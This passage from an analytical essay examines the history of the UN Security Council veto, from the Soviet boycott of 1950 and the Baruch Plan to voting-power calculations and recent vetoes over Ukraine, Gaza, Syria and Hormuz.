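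Stalin's behaviour that spring supports Hickerson. In May, with the boycott still in force, Stalin met Lie in Moscow and urged him to stand up for the UN against the states that were trampling on its rights. Lie had brought a ten-point plan to end the deadlock between the powers. The Soviet side liked several of the points but did not welcome the idea of reducing the veto, even though Malik was not there to use it.

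On 25 June North Korea invaded South Korea. The Council voted nine to none, with Yugoslavia abstaining, to demand that the North withdraw. Two days later it recommended that UN members help the South repel the attack. Seven members voted in favour and Yugoslavia against, while Egypt and India did not take part. On 7 July the Council voted seven to none, with three abstentions, to ask governments that sent troops to place them under an American commander. Malik could have vetoed all three resolutions had he attended. The Soviet government called them illegal because two permanent members, itself and communist China, had been missing. The other members disagreed. The Council had long allowed decisions to pass when a permanent member abstained, and they treated an absence the same way.

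Malik returned on 1 August, when it was the Soviet Union's turn to preside over the Security Council. Time reported that he did not wait to send his letter announcing this, but had an assistant read it in Russian over the telephone to Lie's office.

Klement Gottwald, the communist president of Czechoslovakia, seems to have doubted the wisdom of the boycott. Stalin (1950), in *Letter from Filipov [Stalin] to Soviet Ambassador in Prague*, gave him four reasons for it: to show solidarity with the new China, to expose the foolishness of American policy, to make the Council's decisions illegitimate, and to leave Washington free to commit more follies. He claimed that all of this had worked, because the United States was now tied down in Korea and might exhaust itself in a war with China.

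Kim's *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War* treats the letter as evidence of Stalin's reasons both for the January walkout and for staying away in the summer. The letter should be read with some caution, because Stalin was justifying himself to an ally after the event, and he dated the departure to 27 June, when Malik had already been away for five months. The third reason also sounds like a miscalculation presented as a success. Stalin seems to have expected the Soviet absence to work as a veto, but the Council went ahead without the Soviet Union.

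The letter is more useful on whether the Soviet Union would stay in the Council. Stalin said that this depended on circumstances, and that "we might leave the Security Council again and come back once again". He had returned to go on exposing American policy, for which he needed only a seat, and to stop Washington from using the Council's flag as cover for its aggression, for which he needed the veto.

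The boycott therefore partly contradicts the retention argument and partly supports it. The veto did not stop Malik from walking out in January, because the Soviet Union could not use it to give Beijing the Chinese seat. But the Council acted without him that summer, and he went back to block further action. Staying away would have done the Soviet Union less harm if the Council had been unable to act without it.

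### Ways round the veto

Malik's return blocked the Council again, and the United States turned to the General Assembly. On 3 November 1950 the Assembly passed the Uniting for Peace resolution by 52 votes to 5, with two abstentions. The resolution allowed the Assembly to take up a threat to the peace at once if disagreement among the permanent members prevented the Council from dealing with it. The Assembly could then recommend collective measures, including armed force in cases of aggression. Any seven Council members could call an emergency session of the Assembly within 24 hours, and the veto did not apply to that vote. Evatt had asked for something similar at San Francisco, but the great powers had refused.

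Two days earlier, the Assembly had bypassed a Soviet veto of a second term for Lie, who supported the war in Korea. It voted 46 to 5, with eight abstentions, to extend his existing term by three years. Soviet diplomats then refused to deal with him, and he announced his resignation in 1952.

China had meanwhile entered the war, and on 1 February 1951 the Assembly voted 44 to 7, with nine abstentions, to declare that China had committed aggression. Stalin responded in an interview with Pravda, the Soviet party newspaper. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the interview quotes him as saying that the UN was becoming "an instrument of war" and was taking "the inglorious road of the League of Nations". He blamed an aggressive core of ten North Atlantic Treaty countries and twenty Latin American ones, which together made up half of the Assembly's sixty members.

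After the interview, Kirk (1951), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State* that Stalin's attitude to the UN seemed to have changed fundamentally. Until recently, the Soviet government had complained about the UN but still described it as the most important instrument for keeping the peace. Kirk observed that the Soviet Union was now "automatically outvoted" there. He thought Stalin was implying that only a peace pact among the five permanent members could prevent the Soviet bloc from withdrawing. In March the N.Z. Press Association's *Russia's Implied Threat To Leave United Nations* relayed a London Times report that Soviet propaganda was developing the threat by promoting the World Peace Council, founded the previous November at a congress in Warsaw, as a truer representative of the world's peoples than the UN.

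The Soviet Union stayed in the United Nations even when it had the most reason to leave. At this point, its opponents had a dependable majority and had found a way around its veto, and the Soviet press was preparing the public for a withdrawal.

The retention argument can still be defended, because Uniting for Peace did not repeal the veto. The Assembly could only recommend action. Only the Council could order every member to cut off trade with the Soviet Union or China, and the veto still prevented that. One version of Maggi and Morelli's model fits this situation because it covers actions that can succeed even if some members stay out. In that version, when governments are not patient enough to obey a majority, the best available rule lets the members that voted yes act without requiring the others to join. The Korean War worked this way, since even the Council's resolutions had only recommended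 sending troops, and sixteen countries chose to fight under the UN flag.

The veto gave Moscow less than Stalin had demanded in 1944. A willing coalition could still act in the UN's name, but the veto ensured that nobody could legally require the Soviet Union, or any other unwilling state, to take part.

### Khrushchev's three secretaries

The next quarrel was over the UN operation in the Congo, which the Soviet Union had voted for. In July 1960 the Council voted, by eight votes to none with three abstentions, to send military help to the newly independent country. In September the Congolese president dismissed Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister, whom Moscow supported, and UN officials closed the airports and the radio station, which hurt Lumumba more than his rivals. The Soviet Union could no longer stop the operation with its veto, because ending it would have taken a new resolution, which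 the Western powers could veto.

The Soviet Union vetoed the next resolution on the Congo, on 17 September. The Council then called an emergency session of the Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure, and on 20 September the Assembly backed the Secretary-General, Dag Hammarskjöld, by 70 votes to none with 11 abstentions. Because the African and Asian states supported the resolution, the Soviet bloc did not vote against it.

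Three days later Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, told the Assembly that a single Secretary-General could not be neutral. He proposed replacing the office with three people, one each from the Western, socialist and neutral states, who would have to agree before acting. This would have extended the veto from the Council's decisions to how UN staff carried them out.

The plan required an amendment to the Charter, which the Western permanent members could block. It attracted little support among neutral governments, which relied on a Secretary-General who could act, and it never came to a vote. Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961, and in November the Soviet Union agreed to U Thant of Burma as his sole successor.

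Khrushchev had lost an important argument about control of the organization, yet the Soviet Union stayed, which is evidence against the idea that it would remain only if it could block whatever the UN did. But Moscow kept its veto over the choice of Secretary-General, so it could still block any successor it found intolerable. Lie's extension in 1950 had shown that the Assembly could get around this veto, though by 1961 a similar manoeuvre would have been much harder to get through an Assembly with a large neutral membership.

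### The unpaid bills of 1964 and 1965

The most direct threat to the Soviet position in the UN came in the General Assembly, where it had no veto. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes at least as much as its contributions for the previous two years loses its vote in the Assembly. The Soviet Union had refused to pay for the Congo operation or for the force that the Assembly had sent to Egypt after the Suez crisis of 1956. It argued that only the Security Council could create such forces and decide how to pay for them. France refused to pay for the Congo operation on related grounds.

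Geih, a political scientist, links the refusal to a long-standing Soviet suspicion of international forces. Whenever a member proposed one, Moscow insisted on unanimity. Geih adds that the Soviet position was not necessarily legally wrong. The International Court of Justice disagreed in July 1962, advising by nine votes to five that the costs of both operations were expenses of the organization. The Assembly accepted the opinion that December by 76 votes to 17, with eight abstentions.

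By the end of 1964 the Soviet Union owed more than 50 million dollars for the two forces and was over the two-year limit. The United States insisted that it must pay or lose its vote. Soviet officials warned that they would reconsider their participation in the organization if the Assembly carried out the penalty. To avoid testing this threat, the members held almost the entire 1964–65 session without voting. The president of the Assembly announced decisions when nobody objected. Albania forced one ballot in February 1965, and the American delegation allowed it on the grounds that it was procedural.

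In August 1965 the United States gave in. Its new ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, said that it still thought Article 19 applied but would no longer hold up the Assembly's work, and that the United States itself reserved the right to refuse to pay for future operations. The Soviet Union kept its vote without paying its arrears.

The Charter gave the Soviet Union no power to block this penalty, the loss of its vote, but the other members still did not impose it. Maggi and Morelli's argument about strong states helps explain why. The Soviet Union's departure would have harmed the rest of the UN more than losing the vote would have harmed the Soviet Union. Its importance gave it an informal veto, and would presumably have given it some of the same leverage in a Security Council that decided by majority. However, the episode does not show that the Soviet threat was decisive, because France was in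 a similar position and many neutral states wanted a compromise for their own reasons.

### The great powers that left the League

A veto is not enough by itself to keep a state in an organization. Almost every member of the League of Nations could block a decision, and Japan, Germany and Italy also had permanent seats on its Council, but all three left. Japan gave notice in March 1933, Germany in October 1933 and Italy in December 1937.

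Japan is a weaker counterexample to the retention argument than it seems, and could even support it, because its vote on the Manchuria resolution did not count and it gave notice of withdrawal soon after losing the vote. Italy could not veto the sanctions over Ethiopia either, because each member decided for itself whether Italy had broken the Covenant. But the League had lifted those sanctions long before Italy left.

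Germany is a much better counterexample. The League had taken no decision against it, and Germany's vote on the League Council would have blocked most decisions. Hitler left because he wanted to rearm, and membership kept Germany involved in disarmament talks and open to criticism. A veto can protect a state from new obligations, but it does not release it from existing ones or stop other members from complaining.

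In March 1926 Brazil used its vote on the League of Nations Council to block a permanent seat for Germany, because it wanted one too. Brazil left the League a few months later when it could not get one, so having a veto was not enough to keep it in.

These departures show that a veto is not enough to keep a state in an organization. Many states also stay without one. Most UN members have no veto, and all of them except Indonesia have stayed, including several that lost votes in the Assembly year after year. The Soviet Union itself stayed in the League until its expulsion, although Litvinov had lost faith in the organization by the Munich conference of 1938.

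After 1945, though, the Soviet Union probably did need a veto to stay in. The League could not order anyone to fight, whereas the Charter gave the Security Council power to bind every member. If any seven votes had been enough, the majority that acted on Korea could have ordered an embargo against China, or against the Soviet Union for arming the North. Moscow would then have had to obey, openly defy the Charter or leave. It left the World Health Organization, which has no veto, over much smaller grievances in 1949 and returned in the 1950s.

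### Other reasons for staying

A veto only removes a reason for leaving, so the Soviet government must also have seen some advantage in belonging. Dallin (1959), in *The Soviet View of the United Nations*, argued that it stayed, for some years with serious misgivings, because it judged on practical grounds that membership was better than absence. He pointed out that a strict reading of communist doctrine would have ruled out membership. He also admitted that outsiders had no direct knowledge of how the Kremlin made decisions and had to infer its motives from official statements and conduct.

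One advantage of membership was that the Soviet Union could denounce its opponents in front of the world's press, which Stalin gave as a reason for returning in 1950. It could have done this in the Assembly without any veto. Other members could also criticize the Soviet Union, and it spent much of 1946 to 1953 listening to them do so, as Stalin had feared at Yalta.

Status also mattered to the Soviet Union. Dolff writes that the Soviet state's exclusion from the community of nations after the revolution had reinforced an older Russian fear of seeming backward, which made a leading place in the UN more valuable. Status is hard to separate from the veto, because the veto distinguished permanent members from everyone else. Dolff also calls the absolute veto that Moscow originally wanted an "ultimate fail-safe" against a hostile organization, so he thinks it offered both status and protection.

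From 1960 the end of the European empires gave Moscow a better reason to stay. The UN admitted seventeen new members that year, sixteen of them African, and the old Western majority began to disappear. Khrushchev proposed a declaration against colonialism, but African and Asian states wrote their own version. The Assembly passed it in December by 89 votes to none, with the United States, Britain and France among the nine abstainers. The Soviet Union had voted with the majority on a subject that embarrassed its rivals. Decolonization explains much of its later enthusiasm for the Assembly, but it came too late to explain why Stalin stayed in 1951.

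The best explanation for why the Soviet Union stayed in those earlier years is that it feared what the UN would do in its absence. The boycott had shown that the UN would go on without the Soviet Union, and that Soviet opponents would then speak for the organization unopposed. Withdrawal would have made this permanent. But staying could prevent it only because the Soviet seat came with a veto. A Soviet delegate without a veto could have attended every meeting in the summer of 1950 and still been outvoted, nine to one on 25 June and seven to two on 27 June. Neither the fear of absence nor the veto is a good explanation without the other.

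The veto also protected Soviet membership regardless of what Moscow wanted. In April 1950, during the boycott, the former American president Herbert Hoover called for a reorganized United Nations without the communist countries. The League had expelled the Soviet Union in 1939, but the United Nations could not, because Moscow could veto its own expulsion. Opponents of the Soviet Union could still have founded a new organization.

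## Did the veto paralyse collective security?

The veto that protected the Soviet Union from a hostile majority also let each permanent member protect any other state. Evatt had warned at San Francisco that one power could block a peaceful settlement that everybody else wanted. Later critics went further and blamed the veto for paralysing collective security.

The veto paralysed the Council only if it stopped action that the members would otherwise have taken and that would have worked. A vetoed resolution does not prove this, because the governments that voted for it may have been unwilling to do more than vote. The veto is also not to blame when a proposal fails for lack of support.

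Both kinds of failure occurred on 30 October 2026, when the Council had to decide the future of the UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco annexed in 1975. Russia vetoed an American draft that backed Moroccan sovereignty. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then received three votes in favour and one against, with 11 abstentions. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) points out that the United States did not have to use its veto, because the draft fell well short of the nine votes it needed. The mission's mandate ran out the next day.

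### Who has used the veto

The permanent members had cast 320 vetoes on 265 proposals by 7 April 2026, according to SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Russia and China each cast another on 17 September, over a panel monitoring sanctions on Iran, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Russia's veto on Western Sahara brought the total to 323 vetoes on 267 proposals. The table divides these vetoes by period, using the itemised list in SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) and the 2026 votes.

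| Permanent member | 1946–1965 | 1966–1989 | 1990–October 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 101 | 13 | 44 | 158 |
| United States | 0 | 67 | 27 | 94 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 27 | 0 | 30 |
| China | 1 | 2 | 20 | 23 |
| France | 4 | 14 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 109 | 123 | 91 | 323 |

The powers that expected to be outvoted used the veto most. The United States did not need it while it could count on a friendly majority. It cast its first veto in March 1970, over Southern Rhodesia, a British colony whose white minority had declared independence. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) explains that the United States has since used the veto more than any other member, most often to protect Israel.

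The number of early Soviet vetoes is a poor measure of how often the Soviet Union blocked peacemaking, because 45 of the 75 vetoes it had cast by the end of 1955 concerned applications for UN membership. It vetoed Italy's application six times. Sievers and Daws, in *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace*, explain that Moscow was responding to what it saw as a Western effort to keep out the socialist states of eastern Europe.

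The West could block applicants for membership without using the veto. An applicant needed seven votes in the Council, and Western governments and their friends withheld them from Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Mongolia. A British government list, *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015), explains that a permanent member's negative vote does not normally count as a veto if the proposal would have failed anyway. Veto statistics therefore include the applications the Soviet Union blocked but not those blocked by the West.

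In December 1955 the two sides were close to a package deal to admit eighteen applicants together. On 13 December Nationalist China vetoed Mongolia, and the Soviet Union retaliated by vetoing thirteen applicants from outside its bloc. The next day it offered to leave Mongolia out if Japan waited too. Sixteen states then joined, including twelve that the Soviet Union had vetoed the day before. The Soviet Union vetoed only six more applications after 1955. The quarrel had kept some countries out for nine years, but a majority rule would have admitted only the Western candidates.

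The UN's own list, the Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council* table, omits the votes of 13 December 1955, including fifteen Soviet vetoes. This may be why some totals are lower. Security Council Report counts 96 Soviet vetoes in the Cold War, including 37 on membership, while the itemised list has 114, including 51 on membership. Without the membership votes, the totals up to October 2026 are much closer, with 107 vetoes by the Soviet Union and Russia and 87 by the United States.

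### How much the veto reduces the power to act

A list of vetoes leaves out proposals that governments never made because they expected them to fail. One way around this is to examine the voting rule itself. The sociologist James Coleman suggested measuring a body's power to act as the share of all possible yes/no voting patterns in which a proposal passes. The original Council had eleven members, which gives 2¹¹, or 2,048, patterns.

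With five vetoes, a resolution passes only if all five permanent members and at least two of the six elected members vote yes. There are 15 ways to get exactly two elected members, 20 to get three, 15 to get four, 6 to get five and 1 to get all six. A resolution therefore passes in 57 of the 2,048 possible voting patterns, or 2.8 per cent.

If the others could override one permanent member but still needed seven votes, all 57 patterns would still pass, and so would any pattern with four permanent members and at least three elected ones in favour. With five possible dissenters and 42 combinations of elected votes, this adds 210 patterns. If it took three permanent members to block a decision, as Evatt once suggested, patterns with only three permanent members and at least four elected ones in favour would also pass, adding another 220.

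| Rule, with seven votes always needed | Patterns that pass | Power to act |
|---|---|---|
| Any one permanent member can veto | 57 | 2.8% |
| Two permanent members must object | 267 | 13.0% |
| Three permanent members must object | 487 | 23.8% |
| No veto | 562 | 27.4% |

Evatt's suggestion would have given the Council almost as much power to act as abolishing the veto. The existing rule was still far better than the League's general rule of unanimity, under which a proposal before the eleven-member Council would pass in only one of 2,048 possible voting patterns. Enlarging the Council to fifteen members made little difference to its power to act, which is now 2.6 per cent with five vetoes.

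The measure treats all voting patterns as equally likely, as if each member tossed a coin, so these percentages are not forecasts. If every member independently favoured nine proposals in ten, the eleven-seat Council would pass 59 per cent of all proposals with the veto and nearly all of them without it. If instead the Soviet Union opposed every proposal and the other four permanent members supported every one, the Council would pass nothing with the veto. Under any of the other three rules, it would pass a proposal in 42 of the 64 possible patterns of elected members' votes, or 66 per cent.

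The Council of the late 1940s resembled this last case, with many proposals failing by nine votes to two. The 1990s were closer to the case where members usually agree. Security Council Report found that permanent members vetoed only ten drafts in that decade, the fewest in the UN's history. During the Cold War, the Council imposed sanctions only on Southern Rhodesia and South Africa, but it has since imposed them on more than two dozen targets. The veto was the same in both periods, so disagreement among the powers explains the change. The veto may still have contributed to inaction, since without it a majority could have acted despite the disagreement. Whether a majority would have acted, and to what effect, depends on the case.

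### The forces that were never agreed

The Charter's founders intended the Council to have troops at its disposal, which members would promise in agreements signed under Article 43. The permanent members' chiefs of staff, meeting as the Military Staff Committee, had to work out the terms. Their report of April 1947 contained 41 draft articles, and the five agreed on only 25.

The Soviet Union wanted every permanent member to contribute forces of the same size and type. The others wanted contributions of comparable value, so that the United States could supply more ships and aircraft. They also disagreed about where the troops would be based and how soon they would have to go home. American planners had in mind about 20 divisions and 3,800 aircraft, while the Soviet estimate was 12 divisions and 1,200 aircraft. By the summer of 1948 the committee had given up.

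Nobody cast a veto over these forces, but the veto still mattered, because under a majority rule the four other powers could have adopted their plan without Moscow. But they could not have obtained Soviet troops, since each government had to provide only what it promised in its own agreement. The result would have been a Western force under the UN flag, much like the coalition that fought in Korea in 1950. A force that the five could use together required agreement among them under any voting rule.

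### Hungary and Suez

Two crises in the autumn of 1956 come close to an experiment, because vetoes blocked the Council in both and the General Assembly then passed similar demands.

Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October, in secret agreement with Britain and France, which wanted to regain control of the Suez Canal. The next day the United States proposed that the Council call on Israel to withdraw. Its draft also called on other members not to use force, and to withhold military, economic and financial help from Israel until it complied. Seven members voted in favour, but Britain and France vetoed the draft, and then a similar Soviet one. The Council called an emergency session of the Assembly under the Uniting for Peace procedure, and on 2 November the Assembly voted 64 to 5 for a ceasefire and withdrawal.

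On 4 November, Soviet troops moved to crush an uprising in Hungary. Nine Council members voted for a draft resolution calling on the Soviet Union to stop and withdraw, and Yugoslavia abstained, but the Soviet Union vetoed it. The Assembly met the same day and made much the same demand by 50 votes to 8, with 15 abstentions.

Britain and France stopped fighting on the night of 6 November and had withdrawn from Egypt by Christmas, whereas the Soviet army put down the Hungarian uprising and stayed. The veto had delayed UN action by three days over Suez and by less than one over Hungary, and the Assembly had a clear majority both times, so neither the delay nor the voting rule explains the different outcomes.

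Pressure from Washington explains much better why Britain withdrew from Suez while Soviet troops stayed in Hungary. The pound was collapsing, and the United States would not help Britain support it until Britain agreed to withdraw. President Eisenhower had no comparable leverage over Moscow and was unwilling to risk a war over Hungary. Even at Suez the Assembly's resolution was not enough on its own, since British and French paratroops landed three days after the vote for a ceasefire.

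A Council resolution would have carried more legal authority than the Assembly's recommendation. But the vetoed draft on Hungary included neither sanctions nor force, and Khrushchev probably would not have withdrawn just because the same words came from the Council instead of the Assembly. Hungary is therefore a poor example of paralysis by veto, though it does show collective security failing against a great power.

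### Ukraine since 2022

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven Council members voted for a draft resolution that deplored the invasion and demanded a Russian withdrawal. Russia vetoed it, and China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained. The sponsors had removed a reference to Chapter VII to try to win more votes. Within a week the Assembly made the same demand by 141 votes to 5, and Russia ignored it.

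Binding sanctions might have made a difference. Western governments imposed their own, but China and India kept buying Russian oil. If the Council had ordered every UN member to stop and they had obeyed, Russia would have lost far more income.

Without Russia's veto, the Council would probably have issued a condemnation but not ordered an embargo. Of the eleven governments that voted for the February draft, only six later imposed sanctions of their own: Albania, Britain, France, Ireland, Norway and the United States. Brazil, Gabon, Ghana, Kenya and Mexico did not. An embargo would have needed nine votes, so its supporters would have had to win over three of those five, and China could still have vetoed it.

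By 2025 the Western powers no longer agreed. The United States proposed a short resolution calling for an end to the war in Ukraine. Russia vetoed two European amendments, including one that reaffirmed Ukraine's sovereignty, and the United States abstained on both. The Council then adopted the American text without them. The war continued, and in February 2026, on the fourth anniversary of the invasion, the Assembly was still calling for an "immediate, full and unconditional ceasefire", as Gaston (2026) records in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session*.

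### Gaza since 2023

The veto looks much more decisive in Gaza. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023 and Israel went to war in the territory, the United States vetoed six draft resolutions and one amendment in less than two years. Russia and China vetoed two American drafts. The last three American vetoes each defeated a ceasefire demand that all fourteen other members supported. Washington defended its June 2025 veto by saying that the draft did not condemn Hamas, according to Global Issues' *Security Council’s veto power is ‘poster child’ of global gridlock, says Baerbock* (2025).

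The Council did pass one ceasefire demand, on 25 March 2024, when the United States abstained. It covered the rest of Ramadan, and the fighting continued. American officials called the resolution non-binding, which other members disputed. The vetoed demands might have had more effect with American support, but Israel had little reason to obey a demand that its main ally opposed.

An arms embargo would have put more pressure on Israel. No member put one to a vote during the war, and an obvious reason is that the United States was certain to veto it. Without the veto, an embargo might well have won the nine votes it needed. But the United States supplied most of Israel's imported weapons, so an embargo would have worked only if Washington obeyed a vote it had lost on a matter it considered vital. In Maggi and Morelli's terms, a majority rule would not have been self-enforcing. The Council could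 still have stopped sales by other suppliers, such as Germany, and made the American position more embarrassing.

The veto clearly blocked resolutions on Gaza that the other Council members wanted, but it is less certain that they would have ended the war. The October 2025 ceasefire came from American pressure on both sides, and the Council endorsed it afterwards.

### Operations that a veto can end

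The veto has a more certain effect on existing UN operations. Unlike the Congo operation of 1960, most now have an expiry date, so one permanent member can end them by vetoing the renewal.

In Syria, an expiry date allowed a permanent member to end an aid authorization by vetoing its renewal. From 2014 the Council authorized UN agencies to send aid into rebel-held areas from neighbouring countries without the Syrian government's permission. In July 2020, after Russia and China had vetoed two renewals, the Council agreed to reduce the number of open border crossings from two to one. In July 2023 Russia alone vetoed another renewal, which thirteen members had voted for. The authorization lapsed, and UN agencies had to negotiate with the Syrian government for access.

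In this case the Council had a majority and the convoys were running, but the veto ended their legal basis. This fits the definition of paralysis better than Hungary or Ukraine does, but it concerned relief rather than protection from an aggressor.

Western Sahara is a less clear case. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* warns that closing the peacekeeping mission removes monitors who could calm incidents along the ceasefire line. Russia's veto caused the mission's abrupt end, but the American draft would have closed it in April 2027 anyway and replaced it with a political mission. Only three members voted to keep the peacekeeping mission as it was.

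### Vetoes that nobody had to cast

A permanent member can often get its way by threatening a veto. The sponsors may then weaken their draft resolution or never put it to a vote, and the threat does not appear in veto statistics.

The Council's talks on the Strait of Hormuz in the spring of 2026 offer a rare view of a draft being weakened before a vote. After American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February, Iran obstructed shipping through the strait, and the Gulf states wanted the Council to authorize force to reopen it. Kuwait later told the General Assembly that Bahrain had circulated six versions of the draft in nearly three weeks. The draft no longer contained the authorization when it came to a vote on 7 April, according to Agence France-Presse's *Russia, China veto UN resolution on reopening Strait of Hormuz* (2026). Eleven members voted for the weaker text, but Russia and China vetoed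 it. The list of vetoes includes that final draft but not the stronger proposal that Bahrain had already abandoned.

A threatened veto can get too much of the blame when a resolution fails. In March 2003 the United States, Britain and Spain gave up seeking a resolution to clear the way for their invasion of Iraq. The British government blamed a French threat to veto it, which was a convenient explanation because the sponsors had also failed to find the nine votes they needed.

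The threat of a veto may also lead states to act without the Council instead of stopping them. In 1999 NATO, the Western military alliance, bombed Yugoslavia over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians without asking the Council for permission, because it expected Russia and China to veto the request.

### Evatt's charge and Claude's defence

Inis Claude, an American scholar of international organization, gave the best-known defence of the veto during the Cold War. He argued that the founders intended it to prevent enforcement against the great powers, so critics were wrong to count this as a failure. He reasoned that collective action against a great power would mean a world war, and that a majority vote would not make the other members strong enough to win one without unbearable losses. He therefore thought it safer for the Council to be deadlocked than for a majority to use it to force a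 showdown.

Evatt had already accepted the veto over the use of force, but he objected to the veto over conciliation. The vetoed drafts on Hungary, Suez, Ukraine and Gaza would have sent no troops. The American draft on Suez asked members to stop helping Israel until it withdrew, but this was far short of war with a great power. Claude's fear of such a war therefore does not directly justify blocking these drafts. It applies even less to disputes between small states, such as the fighting on the Greek frontier, where a veto could stop the Council from recommending a settlement.

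Claude's supporters can reply that votes have consequences. In the summer of 1950 the Council acted on Korea without a Soviet veto, and by the end of the year troops under the UN flag were fighting communist China. Evatt's supporters can cite the same war, because the intervention saved South Korea. The war is the best evidence that, without a Soviet veto, the Council could both stop an aggressor and come dangerously close to a much larger war.

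Russia and China applied a modern version of Claude's argument to Hormuz in their speeches to the Assembly on 16 April, transcribed in the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2026). Russia's representative said that the draft would have been a "carte blanche" for further attacks on Iran, even without explicitly authorizing force, and recalled how Western states had used the Council's 2011 resolution on Libya. China's representative said that the veto had helped create the conditions for the ceasefire between the United States and Iran, which came shortly after the vote.

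The order of events does not show that the veto caused the ceasefire. The United States had gone to war in February without the Council's permission, so a resolution might not have changed its plans. Russia's argument about Libya is better, because NATO members used an authorization to protect civilians to support the overthrow of the government. That gave later Councils good reason to distrust vague wording. But Claude worried about the UN being led into a war with a great power, and Iran was not one. His defence of the veto fits Ukraine much better than Hormuz, Gaza or Syria.

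The veto has therefore done less damage than its critics claim when a permanent member was the aggressor, because the other powers were rarely willing to fight that member. It has done more damage when a permanent member used it to protect someone else, because enforcement was then less likely to cause a great-power war, and even an inquiry or an aid convoy could have helped.

### Attempts to restrain the veto

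The Assembly first debated the veto in the autumn of 1946. The American delegation entered the debate opposed to changing the Charter, but its instructions, in *United States Position on Voting in the Security Council* (United States Delegation, 1946), expressed hope that the permanent members would some day agree to relax the unanimity rule for peaceful settlement. In December the Assembly asked the permanent members to make every effort not to let the veto impede the Council.

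In April 1949, with Evatt presiding, the Assembly went further. It recommended treating 35 kinds of decision as procedural and asked the permanent members not to use the veto on others, including applications for membership. The Soviet Union voted against the resolution and was not bound by it. It cast thirteen vetoes in the rest of that year, eight of them on membership.

Later campaigns have sought voluntary pledges. France and Mexico proposed in 2015 that the permanent members stop using the veto in cases of mass atrocity. A code of conduct for all Council members, from the same year, is a pledge not to vote against credible action to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. More than a hundred states have signed it, including Britain and France, but China, Russia and the United States have not. Britain and France last used the veto in December 1989, so there is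 no sign the pledge changed their behaviour. Security Council Report counts 47 vetoes between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 in the previous 25 years.

In April 2022, two months after Russia's first veto on the invasion of Ukraine, the Assembly tried publicity instead. On a proposal led by Liechtenstein, it decided to hold a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless it was already meeting in emergency session on the same situation. A legal note, *GA Res. 76/262 on a Standing Mandate for a General Assembly Debate*, explains the reasoning that the Council acts on behalf of all UN members, so a veto stops all of them from acting. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) calls this the first action by a UN body to modify the use of the veto, but that overlooks the 1949 recommendation.

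Permanent members now have to hear other governments' objections and usually explain themselves, but there is little evidence that this discourages them from using the veto. They vetoed 15 proposals in the four and a half years before the resolution and 23 in the four and a half years after it. The wars in Ukraine and Gaza account for much of the increase, and nobody can know how many vetoes there would have been without the debates.

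The debates have not led to action by the Assembly either. United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024, updated August 2026) lists fourteen, none of which produced a resolution. The Assembly did pass resolutions on Ukraine and Gaza, but it did so in emergency sessions, which it could already hold before 2022. In the debate on the Iran veto on 1 October 2026, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said the procedure "cannot substitute for effective" Council action, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

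Some governments would rather revive the Charter's abstention rule, which bars a party to a dispute from voting on its peaceful settlement. Permanent members have largely ignored the rule for decades. Gaston reports that several states circulated a draft Assembly resolution encouraging members to observe it, but did not put the draft forward during the session that ended in September 2026. A permanent member that obeyed the rule could still veto sanctions against itself.

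## Nuclear agencies and agreements without a great-power veto

Campaigns to restrain the veto have left it intact in the Security Council, but governments have several times designed nuclear arrangements in which a great power could not block a decision by voting no. In 1946 the Soviet Union refused the first, an American plan to put atomic energy under international control. In 1957 it joined the second, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2015 Russia and China agreed to the third, a procedure that could restore UN sanctions on Iran despite their vetoes. When other powers used the procedure in 2025, Russia and China refused to recognize the result.

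### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the General Assembly used its first resolution to create a UN Atomic Energy Commission, which would propose ways of keeping atomic energy peaceful. The commission consisted of the eleven Security Council members and Canada.

The American proposal began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, by then under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, who had run a federal power agency. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace how it changed before it reached the UN. The committee's experts, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspectors could never be sure of catching a government that used civilian plants to make bombs. They therefore wanted an Atomic Development Authority to own and run every dangerous activity, from mining uranium to producing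 material usable in bombs. Countries could still operate power stations under the Authority's licence, using fuel it supplied.

The experts also wanted to spread the Authority's plants across several countries in a "strategic balance". If the system broke down and governments seized the plants on their own soil, no country would have a decisive lead.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report. He returned mining and refining to private industry and added a system of punishment, which the experts had left out. Presenting the plan on 14 June 1946, he listed the offences: possessing a bomb or the material for one, seizing the Authority's property, interfering with its work, and running a dangerous project without its licence. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the penalties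 could have gone as far as atomic attack.

"There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements," Baruch told the Commission. He said he was concerned with the veto only as it affected atomic weapons. His reason was that a country that broke the rules might have a bomb ready before the Council finished debating. He did not explain what voting rule would replace the veto.

Gromyko answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order of events. Governments would first sign a treaty banning atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones, which were all American, within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. Two committees would work under the Security Council, one to organize the exchange of scientific information and the other to see that governments kept to the treaty. The veto would apply as usual. In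 July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts.

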